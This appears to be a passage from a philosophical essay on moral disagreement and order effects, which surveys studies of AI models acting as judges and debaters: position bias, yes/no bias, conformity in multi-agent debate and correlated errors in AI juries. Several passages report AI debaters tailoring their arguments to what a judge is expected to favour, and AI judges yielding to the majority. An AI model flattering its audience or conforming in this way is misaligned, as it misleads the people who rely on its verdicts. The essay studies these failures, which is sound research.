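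Uncertain evidence raises a more technical problem. Horne and Livengood give a rule called Jeffrey conditionalisation for people who are not sure whether a piece of evidence e is true:

New confidence in p = (old confidence in p given e) × (new confidence in e) + (old confidence in p given not-e) × (new confidence in not-e).

Let p be "Ana may break her promise" and e be "the friend would agree if he knew about the flood". Suppose Nadia is 90% confident of p given e, and 30% confident of p given not-e. The speech for yes always leaves her 80% confident of e, and the speech for no always leaves her 30% confident of e. If she reads the speech for yes last, her confidence in p ends at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78. If she reads the speech for no last, it ends at 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.48. The order of the speeches therefore changes her verdict, even though she follows Jeffrey's rule both times.

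Jeffrey's rule allows an order effect here only because of the figures Nadia puts into it. They reset her opinion of the friend to a fixed level after each speech, so the second speech wipes out whatever she learned from the first. She could instead let each speech multiply her odds of e by a fixed factor: 4 for the speech that would take her from even odds to 80%, and 3/7 for the one that would take her from even odds to 30%. If she starts from even odds, she then ends with odds of 12/7 that the friend would agree, or about 63%, and with about 68% confidence in p, whichever speech she reads first.

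### When the right output is "no answer"

The argument against order sensitivity assumed that Nadia's question has a definite answer, but a person's values may not provide one. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives the example of someone in a café who judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and, at the same time, that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. She knows she can't have both dishes.

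Street would normally settle such a conflict in favour of the deeper judgement, but neither of these is deep. Her theory also implies that someone who knowingly makes two contradictory judgements has not really made either, so neither gives the person a reason. The article objects that the diner would then have no reason to order anything, even though she thinks she ought to have lunch and both dishes are cheap, filling and pleasant.

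Street could try to derive the missing reasons from the judgement about lunch. If someone ought to have lunch, perhaps she has some reason to choose any option that counts as having it. According to the article, such a principle proves too much. Killing oneself is also a sufficient way to stop being hungry, but most people judge that they have no reason at all to do that. Street could exempt any option that a person judges she has no reason to take. But to be consistent, she would then have to accept that the traveller who sees no reason to board a plane loses her reason to go to Rome, a result her theory was supposed to avoid.

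Neither "you ought to have the soup" nor "you ought to have the salad" is true, whether or not Street can explain why the customer has some reason to order each dish. The same could happen with Ana's promise. Suppose Nadia's concern for promises conflicts with her equally strong concern for the strangers, and the two don't settle what she would have most reason to do in Ana's place. The correct output is then "no answer". If the ballot offers only yes and no, she has to pick one, and it is not a serious fault if the order of the speeches determines which.

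A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the arguments can be excused on the grounds that the question has no definite answer, but only if the organisers gave her no way to say so. Suppose the ballot includes "no answer" and Nadia still votes yes in one order and no in the other. One of her verdicts is wrong if the question has a definite answer, and both are wrong if it doesn't, because she could have voted "no answer".

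### AI judges in disputed legal cases

Legal appeals are a good place to look for indeterminacy. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the appeal judges had disagreed. They had AI models write arguments for each party, then asked 20 AI judges which party should win. Some of these judges were the same model with different reasoning settings. None of the judges had the option of answering that the law left the case open.

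To test for order effects, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials argued by one pair of models, with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The advocates had written their arguments separately, so the swap did not put any rebuttal before the claim it answered.

Some of these changes may be the ordinary variation in a judge's answers when it repeats a case. To account for this, Suttle and Lillis measured how often each model gave its most common answer to a case when it saw no arguments. Averaged across cases, this rate ranged from 71% to 97% among the 20 judges. A judge with an average of 89% would give different answers on 11% to 20% of repeats, depending on how evenly the variation was spread across cases. The last column of this table gives the same calculation for four of the judges.

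| AI judge | Reversal changed the winner | Chose the party listed first | Changes that repeat variation could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 44% | 3–6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, smaller thinking budget | 11% | 51% | 11–20% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 12–21% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 28–40% |

Suttle and Lillis conclude that, for almost all the judges, reversal changed the results substantially more than repetition would have. By this calculation, however, repeat variation could account for the changes in five of the 20 judges, including this version of Gemini, but not in the other three in the table. The comparison is rough either way, because a judge may be more or less consistent once it has arguments to read. Running each trial twice with the same arguments in the same order would give a better baseline.

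A test for overall position bias can miss unstable verdicts, as GPT-5-nano's results show. The model chose the party listed first 51% of the time, so it had almost no overall bias towards either position. But it changed its answer in 58% of trials, compared with about half for a coin toss. It favoured the first party in some cases and the second in others, and these biases cancelled out in the total.

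Mistral chose the party listed second in 65% of trials. Indeterminacy doesn't explain why the second party won so often, although it might excuse a judge whose verdict on a hard case could go either way. Eight of the 20 judges had a statistically significant preference for one position, three for the first party and five for the second.

### Values that change along the way

So far we have scored Nadia's verdicts by the values she held before the debate. If we use the values she ends with, V₁, order can change the correct answer as well as the verdict. Suppose she starts by dividing her concern equally between the promise and the strangers, and each speech moves her halfway towards the side it defends. If the speech for the strangers comes first, the promise's share falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. If the speech for the promise comes first, its share rises to 0.75 and then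 falls to 0.375. In both cases she ends up caring more about the side that spoke last, and her verdict fits the values she has by then.

A realist cannot use this exception, because a change in Nadia's values does not change what Ana may do. A relativist who follows MacFarlane cannot use it either, because an assessor judges both verdicts by the same framework. A constructivist who scores verdicts by V₁ can use it, and so can a relativist like Dreier if the debate has changed the speaker's moral outlook.

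Even they may want to call the result a defect. The organisers could have decided the order by tossing a coin, and few people would accept that a coin toss should decide how much they care about promises. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assume that the order of cases is an influence philosophers "would not endorse as legitimate upon reflection". If Nadia's original values include an objection to such influences, something went wrong by her own standards on the way to V₁.

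There is some evidence that AI models take on each other's values as they debate. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave three models 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the dilemmas that had most divided the forum's users. The models debated in pairs or all together until they agreed on who was to blame or reached the limit of four rounds. Each model both debated and judged the others' arguments, as there was no separate judge.

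In some debates, the models answered each round at the same time. In others they took turns, so later speakers had read the earlier verdicts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 66% of the dilemmas when they first answered independently. When they took turns, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first, but only 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did.

Claude's answer influenced GPT-4.1 much more when GPT-4.1 read it before giving its own. Reading it first raised agreement by more than 20 percentage points. But when the two models answered independently and then read each other's explanations, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict on only 3% of the dilemmas. A rational judge might treat another's verdict as evidence, but would then give it the same weight before and after forming an opinion.

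Sachdeva and van Nuenen also estimated how strongly each model followed verdicts from earlier in the same round. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a particular verdict rose by a factor of 9.2 for each model that had already given it. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.03 for Claude, so Claude hardly followed the others. Because the models spoke live, changing their order also changed the arguments. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once and note that newer models had already replaced all three.

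Another model labeled up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between two models' values grew by 30% to 60% when they moved from disagreement to agreement, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. Models that changed their verdicts often began to mention values that only their opponent had mentioned. For example, Claude and Gemini adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal liberty.

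We would expect this if a debate changed the models' values and their verdicts followed. We would also expect it if a model changed its verdict for another reason, such as a tendency to agree with earlier speakers, and then had to cite new values to justify it. The labels describe the models' explanations, so they cannot show which change came first.

### Order on the ballot

A verdict may also depend on the order of the possible answers. Suttle and Lillis reversed the parties' names together with their arguments, so their test cannot show which change affected the verdict. A judge of Ana's case might likewise answer differently if the ballot says "no or yes" instead of "yes or no".

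*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated several influences of this kind. Ten AI models, in 23 configurations, answered questions about 20 moral dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials, without any debate. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it, so a consistent model would answer yes to one and no to the other. Huang also varied which answer was listed first.

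Huang used a scale on which 0 means that the wording made no difference and −1 means that a model always answered "no", whether the question was about approving or opposing. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. Huang attributed −0.70 of this to a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for the last option. This split implies a score of −0.49 when "no" was printed first, because the word effect is the average of the two scores and the position effect is half the difference between them.

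GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, seemed almost free of bias on the same test, at −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, varying which letter stood for which answer. Luna preferred the affirmative verdict (+0.42), whichever letter stood for it and wherever it appeared. In Ana's case, a judge like this might agree that she may break her promise and, when asked separately, that she must keep it. Swapping the two speeches would not reveal the problem, because the judge could give the same wrong answer both times.

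Huang avoided the ballot by having the model state its decision in its own words. A second model then recorded which course of action it had chosen. Two families of models did the recording, and they agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. An AI judge of Ana's promise could give its decision in the same way. If the decision changed after researchers swapped the speeches, the order of the answers on a ballot could not be the cause.

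## What experiments show about disagreement among judges

When Nadia reads the same arguments in two different orders, she brings the same values and knowledge to both. But two different judges may value different things, believe different facts or differ in how well they follow an argument, and either may be guessing. Any of these could split a panel seven to three over Ana's promise. A judge who misunderstands the flood is mistaken under every metaethical view, but if Street is right, two judges who value different things may both be correct.

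To tell these causes apart, researchers have to measure judges' beliefs or values before the debate, check whether these predict their verdicts, and see whether the debate brings the verdicts closer together. They have done this for factual beliefs, but there is much less evidence on moral values.

### Judges with different factual beliefs

In 2026, Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 judges, using questions about ten scientific and technological developments. Each judge first chose between two general statements, such as whether or not engineers have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. This choice divided the judges into two groups of similar size, one with a correct general belief and one with an incorrect one. All the judges then chose between two more specific statements. In the aircraft example, they chose between the statement that the United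 States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the statement that it funded some research and gave up.

In the main experiment, 92 people then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, and chose again. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, which defended either the true statement or the false one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned the adviser.

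*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an experiment in which 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. The judges could question the debaters, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to scientific sources.

This table gives the share of correct verdicts in each group, before and after.

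| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues: correct general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Carro and colleagues: incorrect general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*: mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*: sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

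On the technology questions, debate reduced the gap between the two groups from about 42 percentage points to 26. This is encouraging but uncertain, because neither group's gain is statistically significant by itself after correction for the number of tests, and the judges with incorrect beliefs had more room to improve. Even after debate, those judges did slightly worse than chance.

On the COVID-19 claims, the gap was about two points both before and after the debate, so the debate had almost no gap to narrow. A person's general attitude to the pandemic did not reliably predict whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, wrote their questions so that a false general belief would make the false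 specific answer more plausible. The gap between two groups of judges therefore depends partly on how researchers choose the questions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with a debate than with a single adviser, while sceptics' was 4.7 points higher. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because the adviser made them less accurate, while it seemed to help the sceptics. The paper suggests that debate may equalise the two groups' performance, but the statistical test of this was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

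The adviser's effect also shows how a label such as "mainstream" can stand in for another difference between judges. When an adviser argued against mainstream judges who had started with the right answer, 39.5% of them kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics in the same position. The sceptics may have been warier of AI systems or of confident experts in general. A similar problem would arise in a study of moral values. If people who put promises first also tend to distrust clever arguments, their verdicts on Ana's case could differ from other people's for either reason.

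### Better verdicts without more agreement

Chance could explain some of the improvement on the technology questions. The judges who read a debate started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. If many of them had guessed, guessing again would have brought them closer to 50% even if they had learned nothing.

The pattern of changes suggests that the judges learned something. According to the published percentages, 54 of the 92 judges started with the wrong answer, and 19 of them (35%) switched to the right one. Only four of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) abandoned it. If they had only been guessing again, they would have switched at similar rates in both directions. Judges with the single adviser roughly did, since 41% of those who started wrong switched to the right answer and 44% of those who started right switched to the wrong one.

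Still, the judges finished with only 53 of 92 answers correct. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that debate improved these judges' verdicts, but much weaker evidence that it made them reliable.

It also gives a real example of accuracy rising without a rise in agreement. If the questions were equally hard and the judges' errors independent, two randomly chosen judges would have agreed with probability 0.413² + 0.587² = 0.52 before the debate and 0.576² + 0.424² = 0.51 after it. Someone who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the debate did nothing. On the COVID-19 claims, where the judges started above 50%, the same calculation shows agreement rising from 0.53 to 0.58.

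A correction is more valuable if it changes what a judge thinks about related questions. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one claim and then judge a different claim about the same technology. For example, someone who learned from a debate about the 1970s that supersonic airliners existed should be less likely to believe that a crash in 2000 happened during a test flight. These judges were right 50.6% of the time before reading the debate and 58.4% afterwards, which is not significantly better than chance. Their final accuracy was close to that of judges who evaluated the same claim they had read about, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the plausible range for the difference between the two groups runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment was too small to show that the benefit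 carries over.

The same distinction matters in Ana's case. A debate might change a judge's mind about how much promises matter in general, or only about this promise, and we couldn't tell which from a single verdict.

### Differences in ability between AI judges

None of these experiments measured how well the human judges could follow arguments. Ability is easier to study in AI judges, because researchers can show the same debates to stronger and weaker models.

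Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Both changes were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this could be chance. Because the questions had known answers and the judges weren't assigned different views, the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Gemma most likely comes from a difference in knowledge or skill. If two such models disagreed about Ana, differing values would not be the obvious explanation.

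In another set of tests, each model had instructions to hold either a correct or an incorrect general belief. Debate widened the gap between the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4. The version with the correct belief improved from 91.4% to 93.4%, while the one with the incorrect belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded better, and its misinformed version rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

A model assigned a belief may not behave like a person who holds it. Carro and colleagues instructed the models to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. A model that ignores a good argument may be unpersuaded, or it may be following the instruction to answer from its assigned perspective.

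*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared human participants' verdicts with GPT-4o's, with and without personas that included each participant's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, GPT-4o agreed with the matching participant 66.1% of the time with the persona and 67.9% without it. When there was a single adviser instead, the persona raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

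These personas also made the model more accurate than the human judges. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew its persona, and the human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Higher accuracy may be useful in a judge of medical claims. But studying moral disagreement by giving ten models the values of ten people would require evidence that the models judge as those people would, and these results give little reason to assume it.

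### Panels that vote or deliberate

A developer who wants one verdict from several judges can count their votes or ask them to talk it over. To study voting, Carro and colleagues used verdicts they had already collected, sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the second was the best final result of any method they tried with people.

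Most of this gain came from the debate. Individual judges in the debate and deliberation experiments were already right about 61% of the time after reading, so counting votes added little. Weighting votes by confidence may have helped because confident judges were more often correct. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. On a moral question, though, a judge may be confident because she cares deeply about, for example, keeping promises. A weighted vote would then favour the judges with the strongest feelings, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they are more often right.

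Deliberation did less. In one experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. When people talked with two AI models that defended opposite answers, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

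In AI panels, deliberation brought judges closer together but made those with correct assigned beliefs less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, reading the debate raised the accuracy of judges with correct assigned beliefs from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered that of judges with incorrect ones from 10.9% to 3.9%. Deliberation then changed these figures to 84.7% and 15.3%. The gap between the two groups fell from 93 points to 69, mainly because judges with correct beliefs gave up correct answers about as often as the others gave up false ones.

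These judges were influenced partly by how many others disagreed with them. During deliberation, a quarter of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When panels had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 5% of majority judges. The panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, but a developer who measured only disagreement would have counted the consensus rule as an improvement.

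Carro and colleagues also suggest that false answers may have been more persuasive than true ones in these panels, because minority judges with correct beliefs gave way more often than those with incorrect beliefs. But the difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for how confident the judges were. Panels of seven judges that mixed both models and personas did improve with deliberation, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but we can't tell which kind of diversity helped.

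On a moral question, a Humean constructivist would have another reason to worry about conformity, because a consensus rule might make Ruth adopt an answer that is correct only for Omar.

### AI judges on moral questions

In 2025, Carro and colleagues used moral dilemmas, but their only judge was an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It judged each of the 145 questions many times, with different debaters and different speeches. It tended to choose the same answer whoever was arguing, doing so in 85.9% of sequential debates, 84.5% of simultaneous debates and 77.7% of cases with a single adviser.

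Some repetition is inevitable with only two possible answers. In 12 coin tosses, the number Carro and colleagues used for sequential debates, the more common side comes up about 61% of the time on average. In 24 tosses, the number for simultaneous debates, it comes up about 58% of the time. The judge was much more consistent than that. Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they never asked the judge for its own answers before the debates, and in some dilemmas one side may have had the stronger case. They suggest that future studies measure judges' prior beliefs and test whether debate reduces the influence of those beliefs.

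The researchers measured the debaters' beliefs by asking each model for its own answer several times and in different wordings. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for their own answers. Better arguments apparently don't explain this, because another model that compared individual arguments without knowing which side the debater favoured tended to find the ones against the debater's own view clearer and more relevant.

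Debaters that share a moral view could push judges towards the same verdict. In every scenario that set obeying the law against keeping a promise, the models put the law first. In a debate on such a question, whichever model defended the law might therefore argue more persuasively, and ten human judges could agree because of the debaters' shared preference. Swapping the debaters' sides would not expose this, because the law would win both times.

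Debaters can also adjust to the values they expect a judge to have. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as likely to reject a model's own answer, the model often chose to defend the other side, which it rarely did without that description. A verdict that fits a judge's values may therefore reflect the debater's guess about what would please her. On a constructivist view, this could help the judge if the debater points out facts that matter to her, or mislead her if it appeals to one of her values and leaves out another.

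The format of a debate can also make judges with the same values disagree. In sequential debates, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings of models. If half of Ana's judges read a debate in which the defender of the promise spoke second, and the other half read one in which the defender spoke first, the speaking order alone might make the two halves disagree.

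Judges also differ in how willing they are to take a side. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five AI models questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas. The models could give a neutral answer when asked directly, or call a tie when judging a debate on the same question. They often answered neutrally, but called ties less often. On moral dilemmas, GPT-4o's share of neutral verdicts was 53 percentage points lower when it judged debates than when it answered directly. The drop ranged from three points for one version of Llama to 67 for Mistral.

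Each judge model called ties at about the same rate whichever of the five models supplied the debaters. Across all the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, while the smaller Llama model did so in 62% to 65%. Two such judges could easily give different verdicts on Ana's promise because only one of them usually picks a winner.

Radharapu and colleagues infer that AI judges keep their initial stance whatever the debaters say. The share of ties doesn't establish this, because a judge could call a tie in 10% of all debates and still choose different winners depending on the arguments. A model can also be consistent if it gives a neutral answer to a dilemma and then picks a winner in a debate about it. The first answer may mean that the question has no definite answer, and the second that one side argued better. To get a model's answer on whether Ana may break her promise,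 developers would have to ask for it separately from who won.

Where people's answers were available, Radharapu and colleagues also found that the AI judges that took sides most consistently were the worst at matching the spread of human opinion. A realist need not count this as a fault, since a judge that always gave the one correct answer would also fail to match the range of answers from a divided public. A relativist who thinks the public holds several adequate moralities might be more concerned, especially because the AI judges often relied on utilitarian reasons, such as saving more lives. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently.

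The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* illustrates how a panel's membership might matter. It describes two simulated ethics committees, each with six AI personas, such as a nurse and a disability-rights advocate, who debated policies for rationing ventilators and then voted on which to choose. For the second committee, the experimenter replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian and a legal adviser, and kept the other four.

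Both committees voted four to two for the same policy, which ranked patients by their chances of recovery and broke ties by lottery. The totals matched even though three of the four personas who sat on both committees changed their votes. The nurse and the consequentialist moved to the winning policy after hearing about legal risks, while the virtue ethicist left it for a rule against taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

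The exercise shows that this can happen but is not evidence that it usually does. The Uehiro Oxford Institute reports only one debate for each committee, and a second debate among the same six personas might have produced different votes. The nurse and the consequentialist also changed their votes in response to new claims about the law and its consequences, so their values may have stayed the same throughout, even though the experimenter had set out to vary the values on the panel.

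### What the missing evidence would show

None of these experiments first measured human judges' moral values and then had them judge the same moral debate. Carro and colleagues wrote in 2026 that debate experiments mostly use questions with known answers. The one exception they named was their own 2025 study, which had no human judges. They plan to address subjective questions in a separate paper.

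Without such evidence, nobody can say how much of a seven-to-three split over Ana's promise comes from the judges' values. The technology experiment gives some reason to think that a debate could correct Ruth's false belief that the strangers might freeze to death. But its judges never disagreed about anything like Ruth's view of promises, so it gives no reason to expect that Ruth and Omar would agree once they both knew the facts.

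We also can't use the fall from 42 points to 26 to estimate how far a debate would narrow a gap between people with different values. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Two judges who already know everything relevant about the flood, the friend and the strangers would gain no such information. A debate might still help them by exposing a contradiction or an implication they had missed, but these experiments did not test that.

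Improvement would also be hard to identify. Carro and colleagues point out that if a debate changed people's opinions on a subjective question, this would not show that they were judging any better. A constructivist could at least compare each verdict with the judge's original values, but a realist would have no known correct answers to compare it with.

Suppose someone ran the experiment and found that people who valued promises highly nearly always voted that Ana should keep hers, even after everyone had agreed on all the facts. That would explain the split, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone was wrong. A realist could say that their attachment to promises had biased them. A constructivist could say that it gave them different reasons from the other judges, provided the question was what each of them would have most reason to do in Ana's place.

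A constructivist would have more trouble explaining the opposite result, in which judges with very similar values are just as divided as judges with very different ones. The split would then be hard to attribute to the judges' values, so the constructivist would have to look for misunderstandings, differences in ability or guesswork, much as a realist would.

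## What agreement among judges shows, and whether disagreement counts against realism

Suppose the organisers improve the debate about Ana's promise, and this time all ten judges vote that she may break it. The error floor drops to zero. Their agreement may also be evidence that the answer is right, but that depends on how the judges make mistakes.

If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, ten yes votes are about 4,800 times as likely if yes is correct as if no is, because (0.7/0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800. If the judges are perfect copies of one another, the other nine votes add no evidence to the first, and the ratio is only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Real panels fall somewhere between these two cases.

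### Why judges who err together add little

Researchers measure the error correlation to place a panel between these extremes. They record a 1 when a judge is wrong and a 0 when it is right, and correlate two judges' records. The result is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same questions.

Suppose two judges are each wrong with probability ε, and their errors have correlation ρ. If one is wrong, the other is also wrong with probability ε + ρ(1 − ε). For judges who are wrong 30% of the time, that probability is 30% when the correlation is 0 and 96.5% when it is 0.95.

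A panel improves on a single judge when the other members outvote that judge's mistakes. If the correlation between the judges' errors is near 1, this rarely happens, because when one judge is wrong, nearly all the others are wrong too.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of judges. The share of wrong votes has variance ε(1 − ε)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n in a panel of n judges, and ε(1 − ε)/m in a panel of m independent judges. Setting these equal gives m = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which cannot exceed 1/ρ however large the panel is.

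| Error correlation | Independent judges that ten judges are worth | Most that any number of judges can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

### AI judges that share their mistakes

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited AI judges on questions with known answers. For part of the audit, they formed juries by sampling the same model several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. On 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two responses, errors within a jury correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and at 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models.

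The smallest Qwen3 model got 46.3% of these comparisons right alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five. Five independent judges with its accuracy would have got about 43% right by majority vote, because voting lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. Across the juries that Yang and colleagues formed from a single model, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine percentage points, compared with less than one for predictions that allowed for the correlation between judges.

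Stronger judges were less sensitive to order. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places, and the MiniMax models changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. Even the lower rates matter for a jury, because ten copies of a judge that favours whichever speech comes first may agree because they all read the case for breaking the promise first.

A jury of different models can have the same problem. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked 16 small models to judge whether solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct. They then tested all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference of about 39 of the 64,824 solutions. The worst panel, at 88.82%, was less accurate than the best single judge. Laddha and colleagues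 attribute the small gain to mistakes that the top judges share.

Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for a panel of ten weaker judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

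On 300 pairs testing safety preferences, the three models' average accuracy was only 71%, and the correlation was 0.60. Their majority verdict was right 68% of the time, so voting did not help. These questions are closer to moral ones, which makes "error" harder to interpret. The correct answer was the response the dataset marked as preferred, so when all three models rejected it, they may have shared a mistake or a different view of what is safe.

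Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised the effective number of judges on the first test from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong models alone reached 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. If a few judges share a weakness, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

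### When unanimity is a warning

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how misleading a unanimous panel can be. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

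An invented example shows how this can happen. Each judge is independently right on 90% of ordinary questions, but one question in twenty contains an assumption that leads every judge to the wrong answer. When ten such judges all agree, they are wrong about 13% of the time, and when thirty all agree, about 55%. Thirty fallible judges seldom all get an ordinary question right, so if they all agree, the question is more likely to be one that misleads everyone.

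People make shared mistakes too. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people was equivalent to between four and six independent judges, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. But the study's correct answers were the majority answers of 100 people, so any mistake most people make would have counted as correct. A panel from a slaveholding society could unanimously judge slavery acceptable, and its verdict would match an answer key from the same society.

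For this reason, nobody can simply measure how correlated judges' errors are on moral dilemmas. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. A realist could use moral questions that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether Ana may simply stay in bed. But judges who share no mistakes on such questions could still share a bias about promises.

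### What agreement is worth on each view

For a realist, agreement among judges is evidence of the truth to the extent that the judges are better than chance and their errors are independent. Ten judges who learned about promises from the same religious tradition may provide little more evidence than one. If judges from several unconnected traditions reached the same verdict separately, their agreement would provide much more, because a bias from one tradition would probably not affect the others.

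If Street is right and each judge says what she would have most reason to do in Ana's place, agreement is a sign of shared values. Similarity among the judges then doesn't make the panel less accurate, since each can be right about herself. But someone with Ruth's values can learn very little from their verdict about what she has reason to do. Ten copies of one AI model would presumably count as a single standpoint, so their agreement would be evidence that the model is consistent, not that its answer is standpoint-invariant.

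The realist's worry returns if the question is about Ana's own reasons, because all ten judges may misread her values in the same way.

A relativist can treat agreement as a sign that the judges share a framework and that this framework settles the question. If the framework consists of the norms most members of a community accept, wide agreement among the members even helps make an answer correct. The members could still all be wrong about a fact, such as whether another driver could reach the village, or, on Harman's view, about the norm itself. Their agreement would show an assessor with a different framework what they think, but would give that assessor no reason to agree with them.

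Agreement under pressure is weak evidence on any of these views, because judges who give way add no information of their own. A realist loses independent votes, a Humean can no longer tell what each judge's values supported, and a relativist may mistake two frameworks for one. Laddha and colleagues had three models criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, or until they agreed. No group was as accurate as its best member alone, and the best group of different models was 3.3 points worse. A confident wrong verdict may have spread to models that started with the right one.

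### From disagreement to the denial of moral facts

Some realists argue that growing agreement supports their view. Michael Smith points out that people once debated slavery intensely and now rarely do. Enoch examines a general version of this argument, that people agree because their opinions are converging on the truth. He notes Street's objection that evolution explains much of our agreement about basic values more easily than convergence on the truth does. He also concedes that if people don't agree widely about morality, realism loses a possible source of support. He thinks a better argument for realism is that we cannot sincerely deliberate about what to do without assuming that there are truths about what we should do.

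J. L. Mackie used disagreement to argue for a stronger conclusion, that there are no moral facts at all. His argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, starts from the fact that moral codes vary between societies, periods and groups within a society. Mackie did not think that disagreement alone rules out facts, since scientists disagree too. But he thought that scientists disagree because they draw speculative conclusions from inadequate evidence, while moral codes differ because they "reflect ways of life". He argued that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found this explanation more plausible than the idea that most societies perceive objective values but perceive them very badly.

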